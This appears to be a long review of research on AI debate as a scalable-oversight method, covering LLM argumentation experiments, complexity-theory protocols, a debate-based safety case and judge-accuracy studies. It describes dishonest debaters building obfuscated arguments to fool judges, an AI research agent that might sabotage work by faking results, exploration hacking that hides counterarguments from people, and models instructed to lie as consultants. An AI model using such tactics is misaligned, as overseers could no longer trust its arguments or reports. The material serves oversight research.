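| Sentence | Label | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "The government should spend more on hospitals." | claim | Becomes the speaker's opening claim |
| "Why should taxpayers pay for that?" | why | None |
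| "Waiting lists are too long." | since | Adds a reason to the speaker's commitments |
| "I accept that waiting lists are too long." | concede | Adds the statement to the other speaker's commitments |
| "I admit that hospitals need more money." | concede | Ends the debate if the model equates this with the opening claim |

The sentence about waiting lists counts as "since" only because it answers a challenge. If the speaker had volunteered the same reason, the model would have had to label it a claim, which would not show that it supports anything. The model also checks whether a commitment store already contains a similar statement before adding a new one.

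Robinson and colleagues tested the labelling on 60 sentences, up to ten of each type. All three models had a macro-F1 of about 0.60 to 0.62. This score runs from 0 to 1, penalises both wrong and missed labels, and is averaged over the types. The models often confused "why" with "question", which seldom affects who wins. Without these two types, GPT-4o still scored only about 0.75, and the remaining types include "concede" and "retract", which decide the winner. The test also did not cover how commitments are updated, where a mistake can end a debate early.

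*Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations* (2026) tests how well models find arguments and the relations between them in three collections of dialogues, comparing models trained for the task with models that only receive instructions. Identifying the relations is still the main obstacle, largely because speakers leave them implicit. An automatic version of Dung's calculation needs these relations as input.

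### Two rankings of the same debaters

Thirteen computer science students and nine model set-ups took part in 192 debates, of which 144 were between models, 36 between a person and a model, and 12 between people. The students did not know whether their opponent was human. The nine set-ups used GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each in three versions. In the basic version, a single prompt produced the reply. In the pipeline version, separate components worked out the legal replies, wrote candidate sentences for each and chose the most persuasive. The third version added examples from a database of political arguments.

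To measure how persuasive the debaters seemed, Robinson and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of four-turn excerpts from different debates and asked who argued more persuasively. Seven people judged each of the 1,386 pairs. The researchers also ranked the debaters by their debate results, and called this measure "logical" persuasiveness.

Both rankings use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each debater i a strength θᵢ such that i beats j with probability

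e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ).

The method estimates each debater's strength by finding the values that best fit the recorded wins, with a draw counted as half a win for each side. It can therefore compare debaters who never faced each other.

| Debater | Rank by crowd judgement | Rank by debate result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, pipeline with database | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, pipeline with database | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, basic | 3 | 4 |
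| Grok 3, pipeline | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, pipeline | 5 | 11 |
| Mistral Medium, pipeline with database | 6 | 5 |
| Mistral Medium, pipeline | 7 | 8 |
| Mistral Medium, basic | 8 | 2 |
| Grok 3, basic | 9 | 12 |
| Student 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Student 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Student 9 | 22 | 10 |

The crowd preferred all nine model set-ups to every student. When ranked by debate results, a student came first, and students took five of the top ten places in the paper's full ranking (its text says six). Student 9 was last in the crowd's ranking but tenth by debate results. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models sound persuasive without arguing equally well.

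The full ranking by debate result supports a weaker conclusion, since students also hold all of the bottom eight places. The average rank is 8 for the models and about 14 for the students, so the models still did better overall, though by less than in the crowd's ranking. The two rankings order 38% of all pairs of debaters differently, whereas unrelated rankings would on average differ on about half.

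Each student's rank is also based on few debates, fewer than five on average judging by the totals, so one more win could have moved a student several places. Mistral Medium never debated a person, so its high rank is hard to compare with the students' ranks. Robinson and colleagues call their study exploratory and report no significance tests. They used only one topic, and some students said they were unfamiliar with the difference between left-wing and right-wing positions.

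The crowd's ranking is more stable. Individual judges often disagreed, but the rankings from men, women, left-leaning judges and right-leaning judges were each close to the overall one. The models' lead with the crowd is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the judges saw only short excerpts and did not check any facts.

### What a concession measures

The main weakness of the ranking by debate result is that PERSUASIO never evaluates the arguments. It does not build a graph of attacks or calculate whether the opening claim is in or out. Since it implements pure persuasion, a stubborn player can avoid defeat. In a debate between models, each model also judges whether its own sentences are concessions or retractions. A high rank may therefore reflect reluctance to concede, or to recognise a concession, rather than good arguments.

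Robinson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing the results with those of a neutral adjudicator. Their prompts may have made the problem worse. In the pipeline versions, one component wrote concessions, with phrases such as "I accept", and another chose among the candidate sentences. The second component's instructions ranked concessions and retractions as the least persuasive moves, so how often a set-up lost could depend on how well its components followed their instructions.

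Models differ in how readily they yield. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested 13 models by having a simulated user argue with them. Eleven mostly went along with the user, six of them in 85% to 94% of cases, while the other two resisted more. If such models debated each other on PERSUASIO, the more resistant ones would have an advantage even when the arguments on both sides were equally good.

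On questions of fact, a concession can still be strong evidence that a claim is false, although the lack of one is almost no evidence that the claim is true. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models tried to persuade people of claims that were sometimes false. The models conceded in 8.0% of the conversations in which they had to defend a false claim, but in only 1 of the 1,467 in which they defended a true one. If half of all claims are false, a concession raises the probability that the model's claim is false from 50% to more than 99%, while the lack of a concession lowers it only to about 48%.

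These rates depend heavily on the question. Nearly half of the models' concessions concerned a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The models had to argue that it would reach half its ten-day size on day 5, when simple arithmetic gives day 9, and they conceded 54% of the time. In one experiment, the models conceded in none of 702 conversations, while human persuaders conceded in 6.4% of theirs. PERSUASIO's topic involved political trade-offs, where a debater can rarely discover an error as plain as the one about the starter.

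Experiments on AI debate often don't allow debaters to concede. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, for example, forbids debaters from abandoning their assigned statement. This prevents a debate from ending just because one model is more agreeable, but it also rules out concessions that would have been informative.

Another option is to calculate a result from the arguments themselves. *ARGORA* (2026) turns a discussion among several models into a graph in which statements support or attack each other, and computes a numerical strength for each statement. This shows which statements determined the decision and how it would change without them. No participant has to concede, but the result depends on how accurately the graph represents the discussion.

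### Debating well and understanding the debate

A model might follow the rules of a debate without being able to tell a good argument from a bad one. De Wynter and Yuan (2025) tested for this in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* using DE, a set of rules designed for use in teaching and based on Mackenzie's system.

De Wynter and Yuan first had to limit the number of questions and add rules for conceding. The original rules did not deal adequately with concessions, and a model that followed them challenged almost everything its opponent said, point by point. Prakken had worried about such endless challenges in theory, and they appeared as soon as a language model used this kind of protocol.

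The researchers then collected 51 debates. In 28 of them, people debated GPT-4 Turbo with the DE rules, in 10 they debated ordinary ChatGPT, and in the other 13 both sides were models that followed the rules. Of the people who debated the model with rules, 11% said they had changed their minds, compared with 3% for ChatGPT. The 3% figure is puzzling, since 3% of ten people is less than one person. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, because the model that followed them was told to work out its opponent's position and strategy before each reply.

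Of the 28 people who debated the model with rules, ten conceded, but only about three (11%) reported changing their minds. Since most of those who conceded didn't report a change, concession may be a poor measure of persuasion for people as well as for models.

To test understanding, De Wynter and Yuan had five professional annotators and four language models assess the same debates. They judged, for instance, whether the speakers gave reasons, whether the reasons were relevant and how strong each argument was. Agreement was measured with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. The annotators' agreement with each other on the arguments was 0.86. Agreement between the models and the annotators ranged from 0 to 0.6 depending on the model and the question, and no model averaged more than about 0.3. The models were also less consistent. On average,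 they chose the player whose arguments they gave the most points as the winner 55% of the time, compared with 73% for the annotators.

In the version published in 2026, de Wynter and Yuan describe this as a disconnect between the models' comprehension and their skill in dialogue. Their evidence for a disconnect within one model is indirect, because they had the debates assessed by models that had not taken part (GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek R1), to avoid a model favouring its own text. The experiment therefore shows that some models debate persuasively and that others assess debates poorly, but not that any one model does both. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) likewise treats as an open question whether models that can produce claims and rebuttals also meet the deeper requirements of debate.

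The debaters in both experiments, from GPT-4 Turbo to Grok 3, are also much less capable than the models of late 2026. Research on newer models has tended to use free debate. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), for example, tracks when models such as GPT-5.6 change their positions under friendly, neutral or hostile instructions, but does not use typed moves or commitment stores. According to *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026), most work on debates between language models looks only at the final answer, score or verdict. Such results can show whether debate improved an answer, but not whether a model left a challenge unanswered or contradicted an earlier statement.

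## What has been proved about AI debate before a judge

Experiments can only test debate with existing debaters. Researchers can use complexity theory to study which questions a limited judge could answer correctly if both sides argued as well as possible. Irving and colleagues gave the first answer in 2018, and later work has mostly tried to preserve as much of that result as possible under more realistic assumptions.

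The judge in these theorems works in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. *PSPACE* is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win at Go when the number of turns is limited. A program can try every line of play in turn, storing only the current one, so it needs little memory even if the search takes longer than the age of the universe. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer.

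### Why one attack can replace a full check

A small version of their example, counting primes, shows how this works. Alice states how many primes there are up to 20 and splits her total over four ranges. Bob picks one range. The judge checks that Alice's four counts add up to her total and counts the primes in Bob's range. Alice wins if the sum and her count for that range are both right.

| Alice's total | 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 | Where Bob can win |
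|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (correct) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Nowhere |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6–10 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 16–20 |
| 9 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Anywhere, since the counts add up to 8 |

The game tree has a branch for every split Alice could choose, and each of these has four branches for Bob's replies. If her total is wrong, any split that adds up to it contains a wrong count, so Bob always has a winning reply. If her total is right, she can win against all four replies by giving the true split. Alice can therefore win exactly when her total is correct, and the judge counts one range instead of four. Formally, she can win if there is a move x such that the judge accepts for every reply y. The Σ₂ᵖ problems that came up with argument search have the same form.

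Longer debates save the judge more work. To count the primes up to about a billion, Alice gives the counts for the whole range and its lower half, Bob picks the half whose count he says is wrong, and they repeat this on that half. After 30 rounds, a single number remains, and the judge has only had to do some subtraction and test that number for primality. Each extra pair of moves adds another "there is a move such that for every reply". The proof that debate can decide every PSPACE problem needs only the fact that one can write any such problem as a polynomially long chain of these.

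The judge doesn't need to read most of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe a debate between Alice and Bob about a logical circuit. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob then names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads only the gate's name, its output and its two inputs, which is about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for every problem debate can efficiently decide, it is enough for the judge to read a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

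Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues present the link to human judges only as an analogy. The judge in their theorem is an algorithm chosen to suit the problem, and a human judge is not guaranteed to suit it.

### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes what goes wrong when the debaters' computing power is limited. Suppose that N is the product of two very large primes, which neither debater knows, and that Alice claims N is prime. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges, each about equally likely to contain it, and claims for each range that it contains no factor of N, which is true of nine of them.

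Bob can run a fast test that shows N is not prime, so he knows that one of the ten claims is false. But to find out which, he would have to make progress on factoring N, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer, so he has to guess. Alice then splits the range he picked into ten smaller ones, and he guesses again. After six rounds, the chance that the range he picked contains the factor is one in a million. Alice can make this argument without knowing where her error is.

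Bob could tell the judge that one of the claims must be wrong, although he can't say which. But a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long argument that is correct. Every step of the correct argument holds up when the judge checks it, and so does almost every step of the flawed one, so the judge can't tell the two cases apart without checking a large share of the steps.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to work in practice, since Bob might convince the judge that factoring is hard and that his failure to find the error therefore means little. They worry more about what they saw when people debated physics problems. A dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument by repeatedly choosing a subclaim that would help support the answer, and that would probably be true if the answer were right but has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. After enough repetitions,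 the debater either is defending something true or has collected so many useful falsehoods that the wrong answer follows easily.

Honest arguments in the same debates were also long and fragile. One had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out, and the largest disagreement over any of its final claims was between roughly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim.

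This breaks the PSPACE result at the step where Bob picks the false branch. The theorem gives Bob unlimited time to search, but a real Bob has about as much computing power as Alice. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with polynomial-time debaters, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which contains the problems whose answers have a proof short enough to check in polynomial time, possibly using randomness. That falls short of the original hope that debaters could vouch for arguments far too long for anyone to go through.

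### Doubly-efficient debate: write everything down

The first repair accepts this limit and makes good use of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, treat a task as a list of instructions, some of which call for human judgement. In the basic protocol:

1. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob goes through her steps and names one that he says is wrong, or accepts them all.
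3. The judge checks that one step, and asks a human if it involves human judgement.

Alice can no longer hide an error in a claim too big to check. To argue by ruling out ranges that a 2048-bit number has no factors, she would have to write out about 10³⁰⁸ divisions. Bob needs about as long to check her steps as she needs to produce them. The theorem guarantees that the honest side wins with only slightly more work than the task takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the task is.

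People don't always agree, so a second version has Alice state probabilities. Suppose a researcher wants a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out clearly flawed studies. Alice excludes one study and estimates that three quarters of people would call it clearly flawed. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it clearly flawed is close enough to three quarters.

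Here small errors can add up over many steps. The guarantee therefore requires that if the probabilities of the human answers change by at most ε, the probability of the final result changes by at most Kε, for some bound K. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the method saves little on tasks where K is large. The guarantee also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and that separate copies of each debater can answer questions without communicating.

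*Doubly-efficient* debate requires a full written argument. For a contract, a language model would have to justify every passage in steps that a person could in principle check. The judge doesn't have to read all of this, but Alice still has to write it and Bob has to check it.

### Prover-estimator debate: bet on the doubts

Debates that split a claim and follow only one part avoid this problem, because most of the argument is never written out. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to that design but gives Bob an easier job. He only has to say how likely the subclaims are to be true, rather than find the false one.

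1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each answer, and Alice earns a small reward if her answer matches a random draw from his probabilities.
2. Alice splits her claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and bets that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, or makes no bet.
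5. She splits that subclaim in turn, and Bob estimates again. She gains if his new estimates differ from the old one in the direction she bet, and loses if they differ in the other direction.
6. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

In the factoring example, Bob says that N is not prime and that exactly one of the ten ranges contains the factor, with a 10% chance for each range. He therefore gives each of Alice's claims a 90% chance of being true. To gain from her bets, Alice would have to pick out the ranges where 90% is too low, but she knows no more about the factor than Bob does, so on average she gains nothing. She also misses the first reward because her answer disagrees with his, so an error that neither side can find now counts against the side that made the argument.

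A dishonest Bob can exploit this. If a true conclusion needs ten true subclaims, he can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% probability of being true. He then rejects the conclusion while being only ten percentage points off on each subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a *stable* argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If a conclusion needs all of its q subclaims, ρ is q. Suppose instead that two thirds of all studies find a drug effective, and the conclusion is that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4, no matter how many studies there are.

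The theorem shows that an honest Alice earns an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, where d is the depth of the debate, if she knows the answer to every subclaim and has a stable way to split each claim. It also shows that for every strategy Alice might adopt, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to roughly 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. This Bob needs more computation than Alice by a factor that grows steeply with the number of subclaims per split, so that number has to stay small.

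Only the first half needs stability. If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. Mathematical proofs are usually not stable, because one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending claims that depend on such proofs to a proof checker and keeping debate for fuzzier claims.

The second half of the theorem holds only on average over many questions, so it doesn't promise that the judge gets any particular one right. Bob's winning strategy also depends on Alice's. Game theorists call this kind of solution a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other finds the best response. The proof constructs Bob's response with a procedure that uses the true answers, which nobody has, so it shows that a good Bob exists but not how to train one.

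The original proof also contained an error. It defined stability through the probability of each subclaim given the others, and the theorem did not hold under that definition. A July 2026 version uses each subclaim's overall probability instead. Three researchers who found and fixed the error joined the paper as authors and then worked on its successor.

### Instance-optimal debate: pick a subclaim at random

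*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems.

1. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true.
2. Bob may show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case she loses at once.
3. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on how the subclaims support the conclusion, and the debate continues on it.
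4. At the last level, a human judges the remaining subclaim. Alice wins if her answer to it is right.

Suppose Alice argues that most of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption by claiming that 66 do. If most of the papers don't support it, at least 17 of her 66 must be wrong, so Bob has at least a 17/66 chance, or about one in four, of finding a false subclaim by picking one at random. If she had claimed only 50 papers, one error would be enough to overturn her conclusion, and Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as one in 50. He would then object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error.

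The general rule comes from a quantity called *fractional block sensitivity*, which turns out to be the same thing as the stability number ρ. Give each subclaim i a weight tᵢ ≥ 0 so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is the fractional block sensitivity. Bob computes these weights and picks each subclaim with probability tᵢ divided by that sum. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting her wrong subclaims would overturn it, so together they weigh at least 1. His chance of picking one of them is therefore at least

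1 / (t₁ + … + t_q) ≥ 1/ρ.

Over d levels, he ends on a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. He never needs to know which subclaim is false. He only has to understand how the argument fits together, so an error that nobody can find no longer protects Alice.

An honest Alice always wins if she can answer every subclaim and has an argument that is not too sensitive. Honesty is therefore a *dominant strategy*, meaning that each side does best by following the protocol honestly whatever the other side does. This is stronger than a Stackelberg equilibrium, and Li and colleagues expect it to make training more stable. The guarantee also holds for each question rather than on average.

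A single debate is still weak evidence, because with ρ = 4 and five levels, a false claim may survive 1,023 debates out of 1,024. The judge would then need about 4,700 debates to have a 99% chance of catching it. That is far fewer than the 9.5 billion final claims in a five-level tree with 99 branches at each split, but each debate requires a human judgement. Doubly-efficient debate would require only one human judgement, but also 9.5 billion written claims. Which method is preferable depends on whether human time or computing time is scarcer.

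Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better. If the final questions are all different and every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any method that can only ask for human judgements, and cannot examine how people reach them, needs on the order of ρᵈ questions. The protocol is *instance-optimal* in the sense that it matches this limit for each individual argument. Checking fragile arguments with few questions would require a different model of human judgement.

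### When one AI is enough

The complexity theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a polynomial-time verifier can check any PSPACE computation by questioning a single untrusted prover, which raises the question of why debate needs a second debater. The theorem's proof uses the exact mathematical definition of the computation, so it fails when some steps consist of asking a person, and the second debater makes up for this.

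Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two equally able AI systems, one of which tells the truth. They construct protocols with a single prover for two kinds of task. In the first kind, the result stays the same if up to a small fraction ε of the human answers change, so the verifier can check a sample of them. In the most efficient protocol for these tasks, the verifier needs only about 1/ε answers, provided that the prover's computing power is limited. In the second kind, the source of the answers has a simple algebraic structure, which one can give to a database but hardly to a person.

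The first condition is closely related to stability. Li and colleagues show that it implies a low fractional block sensitivity. However, their own protocol also covers arguments in which some subclaims matter more than others, and lets Alice develop the argument during the debate. So for tasks that are fully laid out beforehand and can tolerate some wrong answers, one AI may be enough instead of two.

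### Certifying an answer and learning what people want

All these theorems concern a judge whose way of judging is fixed and known. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues object in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026) that debate is meant to train models, and that a theorem may guarantee that the right answer has a winning defence without guaranteeing that a model in training will ever find that defence. A model also has to learn from people's verdicts what they want, and extra computing power does not supply that knowledge.

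In Lechner and colleagues' model, a Proposer answers a series of questions and argues for each answer against a Responder. The judge then gives a verdict. The judge's rule comes from a set that both debaters know, but at the start neither knows which rule it is. They never see the correct answers, so they can learn only from which arguments the judge accepts. Lechner and colleagues count how often the Proposer's answer is wrong.

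The scoring of the Responder affects how often the Proposer is wrong. If the Responder aims to minimise its worst-case number of losses, every strategy is equally good, because a Proposer that is always right and argues perfectly beats them all. In one constructed example, the Proposer can start with a wrong answer and a weak argument, and the Responder can reply in a way that leads the judge to accept the wrong answer. The Proposer then has no incentive to change, and on average at least a quarter of its answers are wrong, however long training lasts. If the Responder's score counts only the losses it could have avoided, the expected number of wrong answers falls to at most 1.5 in total. Ordinary training would probably discourage such a passive Responder anyway, since it passes up debates it could win.

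Even with the better score, opponents can learn more slowly than partners. In another example, debaters that each minimise their own avoidable losses can give wrong answers half the time, while debaters that cooperate to learn the judge's rule make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that cooperative training deserves more attention. Their examples show that opposition can be the worse choice, but not how often it is. Their cooperating debaters also share the aim of being right, which AI systems may not have.

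The result on judging errors is more worrying. In ordinary online learning, a learner that receives some wrong labels can bring its error rate down to about the rate of wrong labels. In learning by debate, wrong verdicts can cause several times as many mistakes. For every d, there are problems that a learner can master with d mistakes if the judge is perfect, but on which k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to k times d, even when the debaters cooperate.

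### From a theorem to a safety claim

A developer relying on debate would have to show much more than that the game rewards honesty. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what else is needed in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The safety case rests on four claims.

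| Claim | What could make it false |
|---|---|
| Training has taught the debaters to play close to their best | They avoid trying certain strong strategies, so training never reinforces them; or training gets stuck |
| Debaters that play this well are almost always correct | Obfuscated or unstable arguments; systematic errors by human judges; terms that change meaning between subclaims |
| The system stays as accurate in use | New kinds of task; a system that behaved well only because it was in training |
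| The remaining errors cannot cause a disaster | Errors that add up over time; copies of the system that coordinate |

The debate theorems support part of the second claim. They also help with the first by showing that some good strategies don't need unlimited computing power. Buhl and colleagues wrote before the 2026 protocol, whose stronger guarantees would help with both claims. But no theorem covers the debaters' willingness to explore. A debater might avoid a good counterargument to keep people from learning of it. Buhl and colleagues call this *exploration hacking* and say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out reliably.

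The theorems also take human judgements as the standard of truth. Random errors in those judgements should average out during training, but a debater can learn to exploit a bias that most people share. Judges can be tested on questions with known answers, as in mathematics, though they may do worse on questions without known answers. Some true claims may have no step-by-step defence, such as an experienced researcher's correct judgement that a project is unpromising.

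For the third claim, the company would keep training the agent through debates about its answers and actions while it is in use. For the fourth, the agent would work in sessions of perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, and send back a research paper. Developers would use the paper only if several separate debates all found it true, and would reset the data centre after each session. If the agent took 1,000 actions in a session and 1% of them were bad, it would take about ten bad actions on average, so the setup would be safe only if sabotage required clearly more than ten.

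Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not strong with current techniques. It also applies only where single mistakes do little harm. If one bad action could be catastrophic, the fourth claim is false, and further training would come too late to support the third.

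## Experiments on whether debate helps a judge find the truth

The theorems assume that the honest side argues well and that the judge can correctly settle whatever small question remains at the end. Experimenters test these assumptions by giving a judge a question with a known answer, showing the judge a debate about it, and counting how often the judge picks the right side. The results depend mainly on whether the judge lacks information or lacks skill, whether the judge is a person or a language model, and whether the debaters have been trained to win.

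### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

In early experiments, debates of one or two turns did not improve judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clear success, on hard comprehension questions about science fiction stories. The debaters had the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they chose to quote. The study compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same collection of questions with AI debaters and both human and model judges.

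| Study | Judges | Debaters | Accuracy with debate | With consultancy | Unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | People | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | GPT-4 Turbo | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Debate gave no advantage with GPT-4 in 2023, partly because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. When it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, judges got the question right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. They usually withheld the decisive passage, which accounts for about half of the judges' errors in human consultancy. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote that passage. When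 judges got a debate wrong, the debaters' most common mistake was that the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, so better debaters might raise accuracy further.

Khan and colleagues tested that idea by having each debater write up to 16 versions of an argument and submit the one that another model rated most persuasive. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

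In all these experiments the judge lacked a text, and the debaters could supply the missing facts as verified quotations. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, asked what happens when the judge lacks skill instead. They used nine tasks and only AI judges. In three tasks an article was hidden from the judge. The other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, had no hidden information. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task. Compared with leaving the judge unaided, debate clearly helped only when there was a hidden article, and even then a judge who read the article did better. On the other tasks, debate brought a small gain or none.

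### What to compare debate with

Consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat, since a judge in a debate always hears both sides, while a judge in consultancy half the time hears only the wrong one. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is also the wrong thing to measure. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a judge who believes whatever it says will be too, without providing any oversight.

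Their benchmark measures how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth. Let p⊤ be the probability the judge gives to the true answer after an agent has argued for it, and p⊥ the probability the judge gives to the false answer after the agent has argued for that one instead. The *agent score difference* is

log p⊤ − log p⊥.

The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because they come from two different conversations. The middle row of the table is the paper's example, and the other two rows follow from the definition.

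| Judge | p⊤ | p⊥ | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes every agent completely | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Believes a truthful agent somewhat more than a lying one | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| Hears both sides and gives the truth 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.39 |

In the last row, if the two debaters are identical and speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same debate whichever side the agent takes. The probabilities then add up to 1, and the measure amounts to judge accuracy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues consider the earlier comparisons flawed because the measure does not amount to judge accuracy for consultancy.

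An experiment with the benchmark used 100 primary-school arithmetic problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models as agents, some of which had a calculator. Debate gave the truth the largest advantage. A protocol called "Propaganda", in which the judge reads one argument for one side, did no better than having the judge decide alone. Consultancy did worse than that, apparently because the judge's questions gave the consultant more chances to mislead. Adding rounds to the debate had no significant effect.

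This was a small demonstration in which the researchers told some models to lie. If models lie less skilfully when told to than they would after being rewarded for lying, the scores overstate the advantage of truth. GPT-4's failures as a dishonest consultant show that this is a real possibility.

### People who already have an opinion

Unlike the readers of hidden stories, supervisors often already have an opinion. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* measures what debate does to those opinions. The researchers chose ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as supercomputers that perform a billion billion calculations per second. For each development, they wrote a true and a false general statement, and ten pairs of more specific ones. For example, someone who believes the false general statement that nobody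 has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably also believe that the United States only researched supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. In fact, the country banned such flights over its territory.

Each participant went through the following steps:

1. They chose between the two general statements, which showed whether their starting belief was right or wrong.
2. They chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
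3. They read a three-round debate over the specific statements between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned a single copy as a consultant.
4. They chose again and rated their confidence again.

The debaters never learned what the participant believed, and each participant judged only one question. The study kept 507 responses across five conditions. The table gives results for the two conditions in which participants judged alone and answered the same question twice.

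| Condition | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51% | 49% | 20% | 23% |
| Debate, everyone | 92 | 41% | 58% | 21% | 4% |
| Debate, right general belief | 47 | 62% | 70% | 13% | 4% |
| Debate, wrong general belief | 45 | 20% | 44% | 29% | 4% |

Debate changed minds mostly in the right direction, while consultancy changed them about equally in both. The debate group's improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the group happened to start out less accurate than guessing. Its final accuracy was 58%, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so these 92 people were still not clearly better than chance. They ended nine points above the consultancy group, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups this small. The results are therefore better evidence that debate corrects errors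 than that it leaves a single judge reliable. People who began with the wrong general belief were still wrong more often than right.

Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. They were right 58% of the time, compared with 51% on the first question before reading the debate. They may have learned something general from the debate, but the difference could also be due to chance.

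Judges became more confident in both conditions, but more so after consultancy, where average confidence went from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly. After debate, average confidence went from 58 to 68. Confidence after a debate was somewhat related to accuracy. Among judges who had read a debate on the question they answered, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who were at least 85% confident. Only about 28% of judgements reached that level of confidence, so a supervisor who relied on it would have to settle most questions in some other way. People who were less confident beforehand seemed to gain a little more from debate, though this difference was not significant.

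Combining judges helped as well. A majority vote among three people who read the same debate was right 43% of the time before the debate and 63% after it. Weighting each vote by confidence raised the accuracy after the debate to 65%. Letting people discuss the debate in a chat room did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had earlier found a smaller gain when people held their beliefs more firmly. They asked 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. Overall accuracy rose from 63% to 70% with debate and fell from 61% to 60% with consultancy. Both groups improved by seven points with debate, but consultancy also helped the sceptics, and for them the difference between the two methods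 was not significant.

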